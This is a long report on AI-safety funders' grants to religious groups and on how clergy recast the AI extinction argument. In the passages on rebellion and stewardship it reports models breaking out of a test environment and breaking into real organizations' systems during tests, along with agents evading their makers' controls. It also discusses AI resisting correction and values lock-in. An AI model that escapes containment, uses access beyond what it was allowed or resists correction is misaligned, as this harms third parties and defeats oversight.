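|---|---|---|
| Evangelical | 4 | A podcast and ministry training from The Gospel Coalition; small-group sessions in US churches; a Wheaton College curriculum for pastors on the dangers of social AI; moral guidance for evangelicals worldwide |
| Catholic | 2 | A public event by the media organization New Polity; help for Catholic leaders in Europe |
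| Orthodox | 2 | A study of AI's effects on persons, children and families; teaching based on Orthodox theology |
| Muslim | 2 | Ethical guidance in Pakistan; a declaration of Islamic principles by scholars in the Middle East and North Africa |
| Latter-day Saint | 1 | A conference, a "Magna Carta of AI" and a multifaith council in Utah |
| Presbyterian and other US churches | 1 | Media resources and monthly online sessions |
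| Worldwide network of churches | 1 | Red lines for AI and advice on global governance |
| Christian and Muslim | 1 | Help for African religious leaders in responding to AI |
| Hindu | 1 | Moral boundaries for AI and a consensus statement |
| Reform Jewish | 1 | Education for rabbis, work on social justice and interfaith partnerships |

Eleven of the 16 projects are purely Christian, counting the Latter-day Saints, and none is Buddhist or Sikh. The worldwide network of "around 350" churches in over 120 countries is probably the World Council of Churches (2025), which gives nearly the same figures for itself.

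None of FLI's 16 summaries mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction. The Presbyterian project comes closest, covering topics "from child safety to existential questions." New Polity wants to unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI," and the network of churches hopes to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Most of the partners don't describe their work in terms of the end of humanity, which is some evidence that FLI didn't set out to pay clergy to preach about it. But the summaries are only a sentence or two long, so the sermons and podcasts may go further.

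Four projects are each meant to produce a document that others could quote as a religious tradition's position: the Hindu statement, the Islamic declaration, the Utah charter and the churches' red lines. Critics have more reason to worry about these than about a podcast, because a legislator may treat such a document as evidence of what believers think.

### How much freedom the red-line condition leaves

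FLI requires every proposal to name moral principles "in the form of red lines that must not be crossed." It says each group decides its own lines, and it gives two examples. One is the May 2025 evangelical letter to Trump, which FLI helped launch and which opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." The other is the appeal to Pope Leo that Tegmark helped draft. FLI also refers applicants to its own position on AI "to assess alignment," and elsewhere in the call it says that religious bodies should draw lines "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable."

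Applicants could easily work out what FLI hoped to read, but the condition still allows a wide range of positions. A rabbi could declare that no machine may ever sentence a prisoner, and say nothing about superintelligence. An imam could welcome AI tutors and reject AI weapons. FLI even invites projects on adopting technology, as long as they aim for a future in which AI remains a tool.

A seminary that saw AGI as a gift from God and wanted it soon could technically meet the condition by writing a red line against AI pornography, but it would fail the test of alignment. A church with no view yet would have to decide part of the answer before beginning its study, because FLI asks applicants to name unacceptable uses in the proposal and then use the project to make those lines "more specific and nuanced."

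FLI's published terms don't give it a right to approve what grantees write. But later payments on a multi-year grant are at FLI's discretion and depend on "satisfactory progress," which FLI doesn't define. A grantee that came to favor AGI during the first year might reasonably wonder whether FLI would pay for the second. FLI seems to exercise its influence mainly by choosing groups that already lean toward its views and helping them do more.

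Other funders also set conditions on the content of the work they fund. The Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, the Notre Dame center with the Lilly grant, makes smaller grants of its own and wants recipients to adapt its DELTA framework (dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency). This condition is arguably stricter than FLI's, but Notre Dame is asking Christians to start from Christian values, while FLI is a secular body with a position on which machines people should build.

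### The charge in The Dossier

*The Missionaries of AI Doom*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, accuses FLI and its allies of paying to use the clergy's credibility. It claims that safety organizations work with churches because Americans trust the moral judgment of clergy, and that they hope this will "launder their agenda through the pulpit." It blames effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find how to do the most good, and that has funded much AI safety work. It also accuses these groups of astroturfing, or presenting a campaign organized or paid for by others as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

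The article is good evidence that some conservatives are suspicious, but much weaker evidence about the facts, since it gives few sources and is full of insults.

Several of its facts are right. FLI offered grants of the size it states and funded the IST curriculum project, and ARI received money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These facts were easy to find because the organizations had published them.

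The claim that effective altruism "bankrolls" FLI has weaker support. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* records a grant of $100,000 in March 2016. A notice on an effective altruism website, *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, advertised the religious grants and tagged them "Building effective altruism," which a suspicious pastor would see as significant. So the two do have ties. But a small grant from ten years ago is weak evidence of who funds FLI now, and The Dossier names no donor that FLI and ARI share, although its theory of a single "funding stack" depends on one.

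The label "leftist" fits the Future of Life Institute (FLI) badly. FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records a $550,000 grant for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and family formation. That grant is more than a third of the budget for all 16 religious projects. The Gospel Coalition and New Polity are not leftist either.

The Dossier also says that FLI wants to force industry to "pause AI" indefinitely. FLI's 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. At the Vatican, Tegmark asked for a pause until someone learns to control AGI, which is closer to the accusation because it has no end date. But his request applied to AGI and superintelligence, not to the AI tools that FLI says it wants.

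The Dossier says FLI is "paying handsomely" and that groups aligned with effective altruism are spending "hundreds of millions, if not billions" on politics and culture. It gives no source for that figure. Even if the figure is right, and the total is taken as $200 million, FLI's religious program would account for less than 1% of it.

#### What Elder Gong said

The Dossier's most damaging example is its claim that Gerrit Gong, the Latter-day Saint apostle, "partnered with EA-linked groups" and, in an October 2025 speech, invoked effective altruism "as the height of morality." The full text of the speech is public in *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gong, 2025) and does not support this reading.

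Gong uses the phrase "effective altruism" once, in lower case. After saying that profit-driven companies should not determine society's moral compass on AI, he says, "We still need effective altruism," and asks for care and caution about unintended consequences. There the words most naturally mean unselfishness that gets results, as opposed to the profit motive. Gong was born and raised in Silicon Valley and may well have known that a movement has the same name, but he never mentions its leaders or methods. Later in the speech he says that no set of "utilitarian AI algorithms" can speak for our most treasured values. That would be a strange remark from someone who regarded effective altruism as the height of morality, because its critics and many of its members associate it with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Gong bases his own ethics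 on scripture and on people's covenants with God.

His host in Rome, the American Security Foundation, also organized the summit's joint statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI*. The foundation shares some of the safety organizations' aims. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the statement's signatories called for AI to remain under human control, and the foundation says on its Giving Block donation page that it manages a faith coalition for AI "security, safety, and alignment." The Dossier offers no evidence that the foundation has ties to effective altruism.

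The Dossier could have made a better case with the apostle's November 6 speech at the Organized Intelligence conference, which Richardson recounts in *Elder Gerrit W. Gong*, because FLI did help fund that conference. In the speech it chose instead, Gong mainly proposed a test of whether AI systems portray religion accurately, and said the test must be "financially independent." The summit made supporting such a tool one of its action items, according to Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025). One of the newsletter's readers objected in a comment that he would not interpret Gong's words as anti-AI, because the church has invested heavily in AI.

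#### Motives

The claim that safety groups don't share believers' values is the hardest to check. Some of FLI's language supports the suspicion. It offered to pay for "movement-building and community organization professionals to supercharge efforts," and it writes of "activating" religious communities, which sounds more like political campaigning than discussion.

Boyd is some evidence on the other side. He has a doctorate in theology, taught Catholic social teaching at a seminary and told Camosy that the opening at FLI "felt providential." Asked about Anthropic, he praised the good will of the staff he had met but called the company "a major part of a sinful social structure," a theological criticism that a think tank would be unlikely to use as a talking point. Camosy is an old colleague of Boyd's and the interview is friendly. Boyd's faith also isn't evidence of what FLI's leaders believe.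 But a pastor who deals with FLI may be talking to a fellow Christian who came to these concerns through his own church's teaching.

### What can be said in reply

FLI and its grantees have been fairly open about the funding. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) named FLI in the headline of its announcement, and AI and Faith and IST also name it on their project page. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance* (2026) includes a notice of New Polity's event that opens by crediting FLI's support. (The notice gives the location as Steubenville, Ohio, but FLI's summary gives it as the US capital.) Work that names its funder this prominently is not astroturfing. However, the same notice doesn't mention FLI's $550,000 grant to the Institute for Family Studies itself, so a reader would assume that the institute has no financial connection to FLI.

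Some grantees were also interested in AI before FLI offered them anything. FLI cites the Rome statement of October 2025 in its call, so it must have published the call after that. The World Council of Churches had announced a consultation on AI and global inequality by September. *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources* notes that the Ecumenical Patriarchate, whose scholars take part in one of the Orthodox projects, mentioned AI in a 2020 document. This answers the accusation that money created the interest, but it doesn't show that either body was worried about superintelligence. A grant can also shift a church's attention from a concern it already had, such as inequality, to one its funder prefers.

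Defenders can add that the other side also spends heavily. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who want strict AI rules. AI companies court clergy too, and their New York round table took place behind closed doors, according to *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI, developing covenant*. These facts count against the view that safety groups are a rich lobby facing no opposition, but they don't help a churchgoer judge whether her pastor's view is his own.

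The grantees report no pressure. Vish and Khan, of the IST project, write that views at FLI's Washington gathering were "not all" aligned, though IST also says that its project "aligns with" FLI's programs, so the two evidently agree on a good deal. The Gospel Coalition has kept its own tone. Its *Introducing Silicon Spiritualities* promises that the podcast FLI supports will help Christians "move beyond hype and panic." *Get Ready for the Age of AI*, from its Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, whose fellows' retreat FLI also supports, tells applicants for the center's AI course that the approach "isn't Christianity against the machine." Neither line sounds as if FLI had written it. This tone is better evidence than the lack of complaints, because grantees who hope for a second grant have good reason not to complain in public.

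### Ways to protect independence

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Full disclosure covers who paid, how much, and who controlled the content. IST is clear about who paid. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Cultivating and Communicating Deeper Exchanges Between Religion and Technology* also gives the amount, listing $259,662 for a project directed by David Zvi Kalman, with its start and end dates. The organizers of the Organized Intelligence conference named FLI as a supporter at the time, but FLI's page giving the amount is dated July 17, 2026, eight months after the conference.

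Journalism has a good model for disclosing who controls content. The Associated Press article on religion and AI in The Philadelphia Inquirer ends with a note that names the Lilly Endowment as a funder and says that the AP alone is responsible for what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes a similar disclosure in its *2025 Grants*, where it states that it "does not exercise editorial control" over the reporting of a journalism project it supports. The entry for Organized Intelligence on the same list has no such sentence. The omission doesn't show that FLI edited anything, but FLI could easily add the sentence to the entry for every religious grant, provided it was true.

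Disclosure mostly protects the audience. The grantee still has to please the funder, and the notice tends to get lost as people share the material. A pastor who downloads a discussion guide may not tell his small group who paid for it. If one of the four planned declarations reached a parliament without its funding disclosure, the charge of astroturfing would be fair.

Grants without conditions on content would do more for the grantee, because a church could then study superintelligence and decide whether to support or oppose it. Paying for an argument in AGI's favor is a lot to ask of an organization that thinks AGI might kill everyone. But FLI could compromise by asking applicants to address whether there should be red lines and accepting a reasoned case for having none.

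Having several funders is probably the strongest protection, because a religious body can then disagree with one without losing all its funding. In *Give to TGC's AI Initiative*, The Gospel Coalition asks its own donors to pay for the podcast that FLI supports, so the podcast could presumably continue without FLI. Kalman has written for FLI and has Templeton funding. AI and Faith says that he also joined its director and Brian Patrick Green in a meeting to advise Anthropic on the "moral training" of its Claude models. These ties bring their own pressures, but not all toward the same views.

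The risk is greatest for new organizations. FLI said it would consider funding "new religious organizations committed to educating and activating specific religious communities on AI issues." A new organization that depends on one grant has no congregation to restrain it and would close if it lost the funder's favor, whereas an old denomination that takes $94,000 still answers to its members and could return the money.

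## Putting the extinction argument into religious language

The secular argument that AI could cause human extinction has five steps, most of which concern companies, training methods and machine goals. When religious speakers present it to a congregation, they usually replace the steps with images their listeners already know. These images keep some of the argument and change the rest, sometimes so much that a listener could accept the image and still see no reason to fear for anyone's life. Among FLI's guest essays by religious writers, only the Catholic one mentions human extinction.

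### The race: Babel and disarmament

The secular argument starts with companies that can't risk slowing down alone. For this part of the argument, many Christian speakers use the story of the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who share one language set out to build a tower to the heavens, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. Pope Leo compared AI to the tower in his encyclical and wrote that building a future without God is "an ancient and ever-new temptation," according to the column in Mint. In Evangelicals Now's September 2026 report *AI takeover*, the astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson says that ever since Babel people have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security outside God.

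The Babel story conveys ambition better than competition. The builders all cooperate until God stops them by dividing them, whereas AI companies are already divided and can't agree to stop. A listener who took the story literally might conclude that God dislikes worldwide agreements, which many safety organizations want. The story also doesn't convey extinction, since nobody dies at Babel. It does add pride, which makes the race a sin as well as a danger, and God intervenes before the builders finish.

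Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, has a better image for the race, which he calls a "kind of prisoner's dilemma" in OSV News' *Security issues show AI needs greater human oversight, say Catholic experts*. In such a dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Leo's encyclical speaks of "disarming" AI, and Camosy takes this to include disarming the race itself. Disarmament involves rivals, mutual fear and a remedy that works only if the others join in. Catholics also know the word from decades of Church teaching on nuclear weapons.

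### Superintelligence: the digital god

The Future of Life Institute says that Tegmark went to the Vatican to warn against the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI to which we could lose control." Joseph Hutchinson, the Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God." A writer in Premier Christianity moves from a dull Text-to-Jesus app and a chatbot's message, "I'm praying for you," to the technology ethicist Tristan Harris's warning about an AI arms race. These are different dangers, and the word "god" makes it easy to shift from one to another.

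A deeper problem with calling AI an idol is that the idols of Psalm 115 are powerless. They have mouths but cannot speak and hands but cannot feel, and the psalmist mocks them for it. The extinction argument is about something with too much power, so a listener who hears AI called an idol may reasonably conclude that AI is a fraud.

In *The Future and the Artificial*, FLI's Islamic essay, Chaudhary (2024) comes close to this conclusion. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who in the Qur'an make staffs and ropes look like living snakes. He compares the models to the golden calf, which a man called al-Samiri persuaded the people to make by melting down their gold. Chaudhary argues that companies now melt down humanity's books and art in the same way, and that people venerate the result because it makes sounds, as the calf did. He thinks AI's promoters exaggerate what it is and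 use the illusion to gain power. This is a good reason to resist the companies, but someone who believes AI's intelligence is hollow has little reason to fear that it will outwit its overseers.

Benanti, the Vatican's AI adviser, runs into a similar difficulty. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he says that an algorithm lacks the "divine spark" of the human soul and that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. He would allow superintelligence only with a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and with clear public consent. A reader commented that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so their absence doesn't limit what AI might be able to do. The reader is right, because a system can find a weakness in a computer network, for example, without having a soul.

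Calling AGI a false god also adds a charge of blasphemy, which does not depend on the probability of extinction. If building a digital god is a sin, a company that proved its AGI safe would have answered the secular argument but not the religious one. This makes the religious argument more useful to an organization that wants a permanent ban than to one that wants believers to follow the evidence.

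The idolatry metaphor also does not suit every religion. Many Hindus worship before consecrated images, and Christian missionaries long used "idolatry" as an insult against them. Pandya does not use the metaphor in his essay for FLI.

### Goals nobody wrote: the child and the rebel

In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, Kalman (2024) prefers to think of AI as humanity's child rather than as a god. He sees some heresy in both ideas but much more danger in the second. If AI is humanity's child, people are in something like God's position toward humanity, worrying that their creation will go wrong because its "code" isn't clear enough. Kalman writes that developers call this the alignment problem and Jews call it "all of history."

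The story of Israel after Sinai is the best religious version of the third step, which is about makers who can't be sure what their systems will want. The Hebrew Bible is full of people who struggle to do right long after God gave them the law, which shows why good instructions aren't enough. But the story leaves out the chance that there will be no time for correction. God remains stronger than Israel and can correct it over many generations, while the extinction argument is about makers who become weaker than what they made.

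Comparing AI to a child also implies that people have duties toward it. Kalman thinks people should seriously consider giving some degree of personhood to machines that present themselves as people, while Benanti insists that AI systems must never have rights. The comparison may be awkward for a safety organization that wants operators to be free to switch off a dangerous system.

Another familiar story is about a creature that rebels against its creator. Matthew Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic chatbot, thinks this story misleads people about recent events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment while solving a task and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anthropic then found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. According to Sanders, Claude mistook the companies for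 part of its exercise. "That is not rebellion. It is obedience, and it ought to worry us more," he told OSV News. He said that talk of AI going rogue attributes to the systems a will they lack and shifts responsibility away from the people who had switched off the safeguards.

Sanders is closer to the technical argument than a preacher who compares AI to a fallen angel. A system can resist correction without malice if correction gets in the way of its goal. But "obedience" isn't quite right for the OpenAI case, because those models defeated the containment OpenAI had built in order to pursue the task it had given them.

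Some religious speakers make the argument without imagery. In The Dialog's *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI* (2026), Brian Patrick Green explains that an AI able to program its own successors could produce "values lock-in," in which the first system's values pass to all later ones and people can no longer change them. The Trans-European Division of the Seventh-day Adventist Church also explains AGI and superintelligence to its readers in plain terms. Churchgoers can follow these explanations, which keep the mechanism that most of the images leave out.

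### Loss of control: stewards, builders and free will

Many believers think God has entrusted the earth to people as its stewards. Dyer (2026), in *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology*, calls AI a gift from God that people must use well, like a shovel or a scythe. The idea of stewardship conveys a duty of care, but it assumes that people are in charge, and in the fourth step of the secular argument they no longer are.

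*Answering Divine Love*, a paper on Islam and superintelligence, takes up this weakness. Sunni scholars before the modern era distinguished human beings from angels partly by their stewardship, and the paper argues that a superintelligence would remove this distinction because it would exceed people in intelligence and power. The paper finds a safer basis for human worth in the capacity to respond to God's love, an idea it draws from the medieval mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī. This idea may comfort believers if superintelligence arrives, but it gives them less reason to prevent it.

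Another of Dyer's images works better. Deuteronomy 22:8 tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet, or low wall, around the flat roof, so that the house doesn't bear guilt for bloodshed if someone falls off. The law applies even if the builder thinks a fall is unlikely, so it leaves room for probability, as few of these images do. It also puts the duty on the builder, and Dyer says that the burden of AI safety likewise belongs first to the few companies with the power to build. He adds that being able to build higher doesn't oblige anyone to do so. After the news of AI agents evading their makers' controls, he doubts that people can still trust companies to build their own parapets.

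The comparison between a parapet and AI safeguards has limits. Builders know how to make a parapet, but nobody yet has a reliable safeguard for superintelligence. A superintelligence might also look for gaps in its safeguards, which a roof can't do. And because the verse is about one person falling, a preacher who wants to convey the scale of the danger has to explain it separately.

Hindu and Buddhist writers for FLI use some of the safety researchers' vocabulary to describe different concerns. Pandya uses "loss of control" mostly to mean the loss of free will. He links free will to the Sanskrit term *purushartha* and considers it necessary for spiritual growth. An AI could take it away by making people's decisions for them, even while following every instruction its makers gave it.

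Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, applies the term "existential risk" to the digital attention economy. He argues that systems built to capture attention also shape what people want. In his view, people without freedom of attention have no freedom of intention and can no longer tell choice from compulsion. Making AI do what its users want would not solve this, he argues, because it would amplify wants that already conflict. He calls this the "alignment predicament." He also considers the risks urgent, expecting them to become real within one or two decades, whereas climate change developed over centuries. But his essay describes no threat to human survival, so a safety organization would be wrong to count him as a supporter of the extinction argument because he uses the term "existential risk."

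### Extinction: work, life and the watchman

Many religious writers end the argument with people becoming useless, rather than with everyone dying as in the secular version. Dyer explains that the Protestant reformers saw ordinary work as a calling, so a cobbler thanked God by making good shoes. He fears that AI will produce "work with no connection to our souls" and concentrate power in companies that control access to computing. Pandya says people are "slowly becoming irrelevant" and fears a mass of disillusioned people who don't know whether their lives matter.

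Congregations can understand this argument at once because they know people who have lost jobs. It also describes a real harm that secular arguments about survival can leave out, since a person might live comfortably and still feel that life has no point. But a church persuaded by it could reasonably ask for retraining, shorter hours or a guaranteed income, and then have no further objection to AGI.

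Green (2024), in *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, is the essayist whose argument still deals with death. He reasons that God is existence itself, that love and reason both require living people, and that the survival of the species is therefore a basic moral value. He cites papal teaching that the Church must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction," and he ends with the command in Deuteronomy to choose life. He does not estimate how likely extinction is. He admits that some people expect faster development to protect humanity better and that it is unclear who is right, though he reads the Church's teaching as favoring caution. A believer could accept all his premises and still disagree with FLI about AGI.

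A preacher might use Ezekiel's watchman to convey urgency. In the passage printed in *The Watchman* (2026), God tells the prophet that if he fails to warn a wicked man, the man will die for his sins and God will hold the prophet responsible for his blood. If the prophet does warn him, the prophet has saved himself, whether or not the man listens. The passage works well to show why someone should speak up before knowing how an audience will respond. But it also makes silence a sin, which is a harsh message for a pastor who merely finds the technical argument unconvincing.

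The watchman also has a certainty that no AI researcher has, since he passes on what he has heard from God. The verses just before that passage fit AI better, because the watchman there must blow his trumpet when he sees an army coming that threatens the whole town. The comparison is still imperfect, since he can see the army and an AI researcher is forecasting a danger.

### Whether God would allow it

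Even a perfect translation may fail with believers who hold that God will not let humanity die out. Joseph Mattera makes the case for this in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026). His argument has four parts:

1. The world belongs to God, and people are only its stewards. No company, government or machine has the moral authority to decide whether humanity continues.
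2. God sets limits to human evil. He intervened at Babel, and in Matthew 24:22 Jesus speaks of days so terrible that nobody would survive if God did not cut them short.
3. The Bible tells how history ends, with the victory of Christ, resurrection, judgment and a renewed creation. It does not end with machines ruling the ruins.
4. God's purposes cannot fail, as Isaiah 46 says, whatever companies and nations may plan.

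The first part does little to support the conclusion, since a murderer can kill without any moral authority to do so. The other three are serious arguments to anyone who accepts Mattera's reading of the Bible. A safety organization has no evidence that could refute them, because they depend on a belief about God rather than about AI.

But Mattera himself says that people can cause "enormous devastation." He also cites the Flood as proof of God's authority over humanity, and in Genesis only eight people survive it. A promise that humanity will continue therefore doesn't guarantee that most people will live.

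Katir (2026) makes a weaker, Hindu version of the objection in *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*. He accepts that malicious programming or misuse could annihilate mankind, but thinks that belief in a divine purpose should make Hindus hopeful. Someone with this hope could easily support strict AI laws.

The best reply to Mattera is that a catastrophe short of extinction would still be a great evil. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and Christians who trusted God did not consider it acceptable. A believer can also hold that God protects people partly through humans who give warnings, as the watchman does.

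People who use this reply should admit that the secular argument describes a system nobody can stop, and gives no reason why such a system would kill a third of humanity and leave the rest. A speaker who wants to talk about a lesser catastrophe has to describe one, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover attempt that people defeat. Otherwise the speaker has to say that God would step in at the final stage, which only a believer can say sincerely.

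### A worked example without extinction

Suppose, using invented odds to illustrate the reasoning, that there is a 5% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe that kills a third of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or about 2.67 billion. Multiplying that number by 5% gives about 133 million expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths if the same risk were taken many times.

The number is larger than most estimates of the total dead in the Second World War. It excludes people not yet born and is consistent with Mattera's argument. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected death toll would still be about 2.7 million.

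A pastor may object that God does not ask people to make calculations about human lives. The pastor can then use the calculation as a private check and say in the sermon that nobody should take a one-in-twenty chance with billions of their neighbors. A more serious objection is that someone who trusts God to prevent extinction may also trust him to prevent smaller disasters, and so would put the chance far below 5%. The obvious answer is that God has permitted very large disasters before, including wars and plagues.

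### Leaving out future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, would say the example leaves out most of what is at stake. Suppose 100 billion people would live in the future if humanity survived. A 5% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 5.4 billion lives, including people alive now, or about 40 times as many as in the example. If the future population were larger, the present generation would hardly affect the total.

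Speakers often leave this reasoning out of religious talks because it treats extinction as far worse than any other disaster, and many believers rule extinction out. Some Christians expect Christ to return long before another 100 billion people are born. The reasoning also sounds like effective altruism, which The Dossier's readers have learned to distrust. Religious audiences can care about descendants without this reasoning, as Green shows when he quotes the biblical call to choose life so that "we and our children may live."

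A speaker can honestly leave out longtermism if they would make the same request without it. An expected 133 million deaths is enough reason for a short pause or mandatory safety tests, but a very long halt is harder to justify. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. After about 22 years, the halt would have caused more deaths than it prevented, even if it had removed the danger completely. Someone who wants a halt lasting generations probably relies on the value of future people, or on some religious reason, and ought to tell the audience which. Whatever the request, a speaker who believes in longtermism should be ready to say so when a pastor asks about it, and to add that the pastor needn't agree.

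### How believers received the warnings in September 2026

In early September 2026, shortly before the company heads called for a slowdown, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Evangelicals Now asked five British Christian scientists and thinkers about this estimate, and several were doubtful.

Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, said he was "a little cynical" about companies that began urging caution just as their investments and share prices looked shaky. The timing is a fair reason to question their motives but a weaker reason to reject the warning, because, as he said, people outside the companies had urged caution for years. The evangelical writer Russell Moore made much the same point in the title of his piece, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026).

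The lesser-catastrophe argument is meant for people like John Wyatt, a research scientist with the AI Christian Partnership. He thought that human extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people.

David Watts, a biophysicist, went further and called the belief in inevitable superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview. He argued that machines could fully replace humanity only by using robots, that robots need electricity, and that people lived without it for millennia. But the world had only about a billion people in 1800, before electric power, and 8 billion probably could not survive without it. An AI also would not need robots to kill people if it could help someone make a biological weapon, a danger that Dario Amodei discussed in his essay calling for a slowdown. Watts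 also expected rival superintelligent factions to fight one another, which could endanger people nearby.

Wilkinson blamed hype on both sides and advised caution. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, came closest to the providence objection when he found hope in Babel as a reminder of "God's continuing plans for humanity." The others gave reasons that an atheist could give, such as money, hype and the limits of robots. A safety organization's reply about providence would not have addressed those reasons.

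The Catholic experts who spoke to OSV News that month were more receptive. Sanders told Christian that the calls for a slowdown were "reasonable" and "overdue," and Green took them just as seriously. Catholics were also already closer to this position. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that the pope had spoken of a pause well before September. But Sanders was never calling for an end to AI, and by November he was saying that going ahead with it was "absolutely worth the risk" (Clarke, 2026, *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*). His company builds on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has a business reason to want AI development to continue carefully.

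Most of these seven people work on science or technology, and they are not representative of British evangelicals or American Catholics. But they show that a believer can reject the extinction claim and still fear a catastrophe, or support a slowdown and still want the technology.

### End-times preaching and borrowed scripture

Hutchinson's sermon in South Carolina shows how a warning can work as preaching without moving people to act. In a Wall Street Journal column republished by Mint, Tim Higgins describes Hutchinson linking AI surveillance to the final disasters in the Book of Revelation. Hutchinson said that the more people predict doom, the more others decide that "the preacher must have been right." He expects the rapture, in which Christ takes believers up to heaven, and many who expect it think it will come before the worst suffering. He told Higgins that what he sees coming "doesn't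 scare me," though it bothers him for the sake of people who aren't ready.

In Hutchinson's view, an AI catastrophe would confirm prophecy, and people should prepare for it by turning to God. He isn't asking for disaster and hopes AI will find cures, but he still opposes a slowdown, so AI lobbyists would have no reason to worry about his sermon.

Retelling the extinction argument as an end-times story also changes who suffers. According to Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, these stories usually start with a corrupt world and a prophecy, followed by a tribulation that only the worthy survive. In the secular argument, a pathogen or a hostile machine would kill the faithful along with everyone else. A congregation that expects to survive may feel little need to prevent the catastrophe.

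Some Christians answer this from within their own tradition. WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI* draws on an argument by Jon Askonas of the Catholic University of America that Christians do not face the future as "passive spectators of collapse." Pandya quotes the founder of his movement, who said in 1987 that people should respond to dark times by working together rather than despairing. A pastor could use either idea in a sermon on Revelation without giving up any belief about how the world ends.

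Outsiders who borrow scripture can also do harm by getting it wrong. After the atomic bombings of 1945, The New York Times wrote that Americans had "sowed the whirlwind." In the Book of Hosea, people sow the wind and reap the whirlwind, so the newspaper lost the point that the harvest is worse than the seed. Few readers would have minded, but someone from a safety organization would give real offense by telling a mosque's congregation that Aaron made the golden calf, as he does in Exodus. In the Qur'an, al-Samiri makes it, and Aaron is a prophet who tries to stop the people from worshiping it. Quoting only the first half of Matthew 24:22 to show that Jesus foresaw extinction would be just as bad, since the second half says that God will prevent it.

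### One sentence for two congregations

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* gives an expert's answer to a survey about AI. The expert's main claim is that AI will surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course, and that humanity could then lose all its power and go extinct. The expert thought this could be more likely than not. The two versions below are invented.

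For a Baptist congregation that expects Christ's return:

> God holds the future, and no machine will overturn his promises. But he has let people do terrible harm before, and some of the people building AI now say they may soon be unable to control it. The law of Moses told a builder to put a wall around his roof before anyone fell, and we should ask AI developers to take the same care.

For a Muslim study circle:

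> Some researchers expect AI to surpass us at nearly every kind of thinking within about five years, and fear that we could then lose control of it and even die out. Life and death belong to God. We will still answer to him for the trust he gave us, so we should not hand that trust to a machine that nobody can correct.

The Baptist version replaces extinction with "terrible harm," five years with "soon," and the expert's forecast with AI developers' own statements. It adds a duty and avoids a dispute about providence. The demand is also much weaker, because a listener could decide that ordinary safety testing is enough.

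The Muslim version keeps the date and the possibility of extinction but presents both as the opinion of some researchers. The trust it refers to is the one in Qur'an 33:72, which the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused and humanity accepted. An imam should check this use of the verse before publication.

Neither version gives the expert's odds or explains why a machine would resist correction. Someone in either congregation is likely to ask, and the speaker will need the secular argument to answer.

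## Teaching congregations, and whether to begin with extinction or present harms

Two projects with ties to AI safety now offer American congregations courses that run for several weeks. That leaves time to explain why a machine might resist correction and to take questions. A preacher, who may have twenty minutes, can present one image but rarely has time for that explanation. Anyone who writes or teaches a course has to decide how much of it to devote to extinction, and whether to cover extinction before or after the harms that parents and workers already know about.

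### The courses from AI and Faith and IST

By November 2026, AI and Faith and IST had published two free courses of five units each, one for Muslim groups and one for Christian groups. The Muslim course has a participant handbook, a facilitator's guide and slides. The Christian course has a study guide, a moderator's guide and videos that discuss ethical questions through a theological reading of Scripture. The facilitator can be a religious leader, someone who knows technology or anyone else who is willing.

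A group can meet weekly, before or after services, or work through everything in a weekend. In the fifth unit, its members decide how to apply what they have learned. The project's instructions say that members "may (and likely will!)" go different ways, and encourage them to discuss AI at home, in their community and in public policy.

The Institute for Security and Technology announced the themes in March 2026, which were knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of rapidly advancing technologies. It promised to cover "technical questions of control and alignment" as well as trust, moral responsibility and the danger of placing too much hope in systems that people don't fully understand. The plan therefore clearly includes loss of control, but the Institute didn't mention extinction in the announcement.

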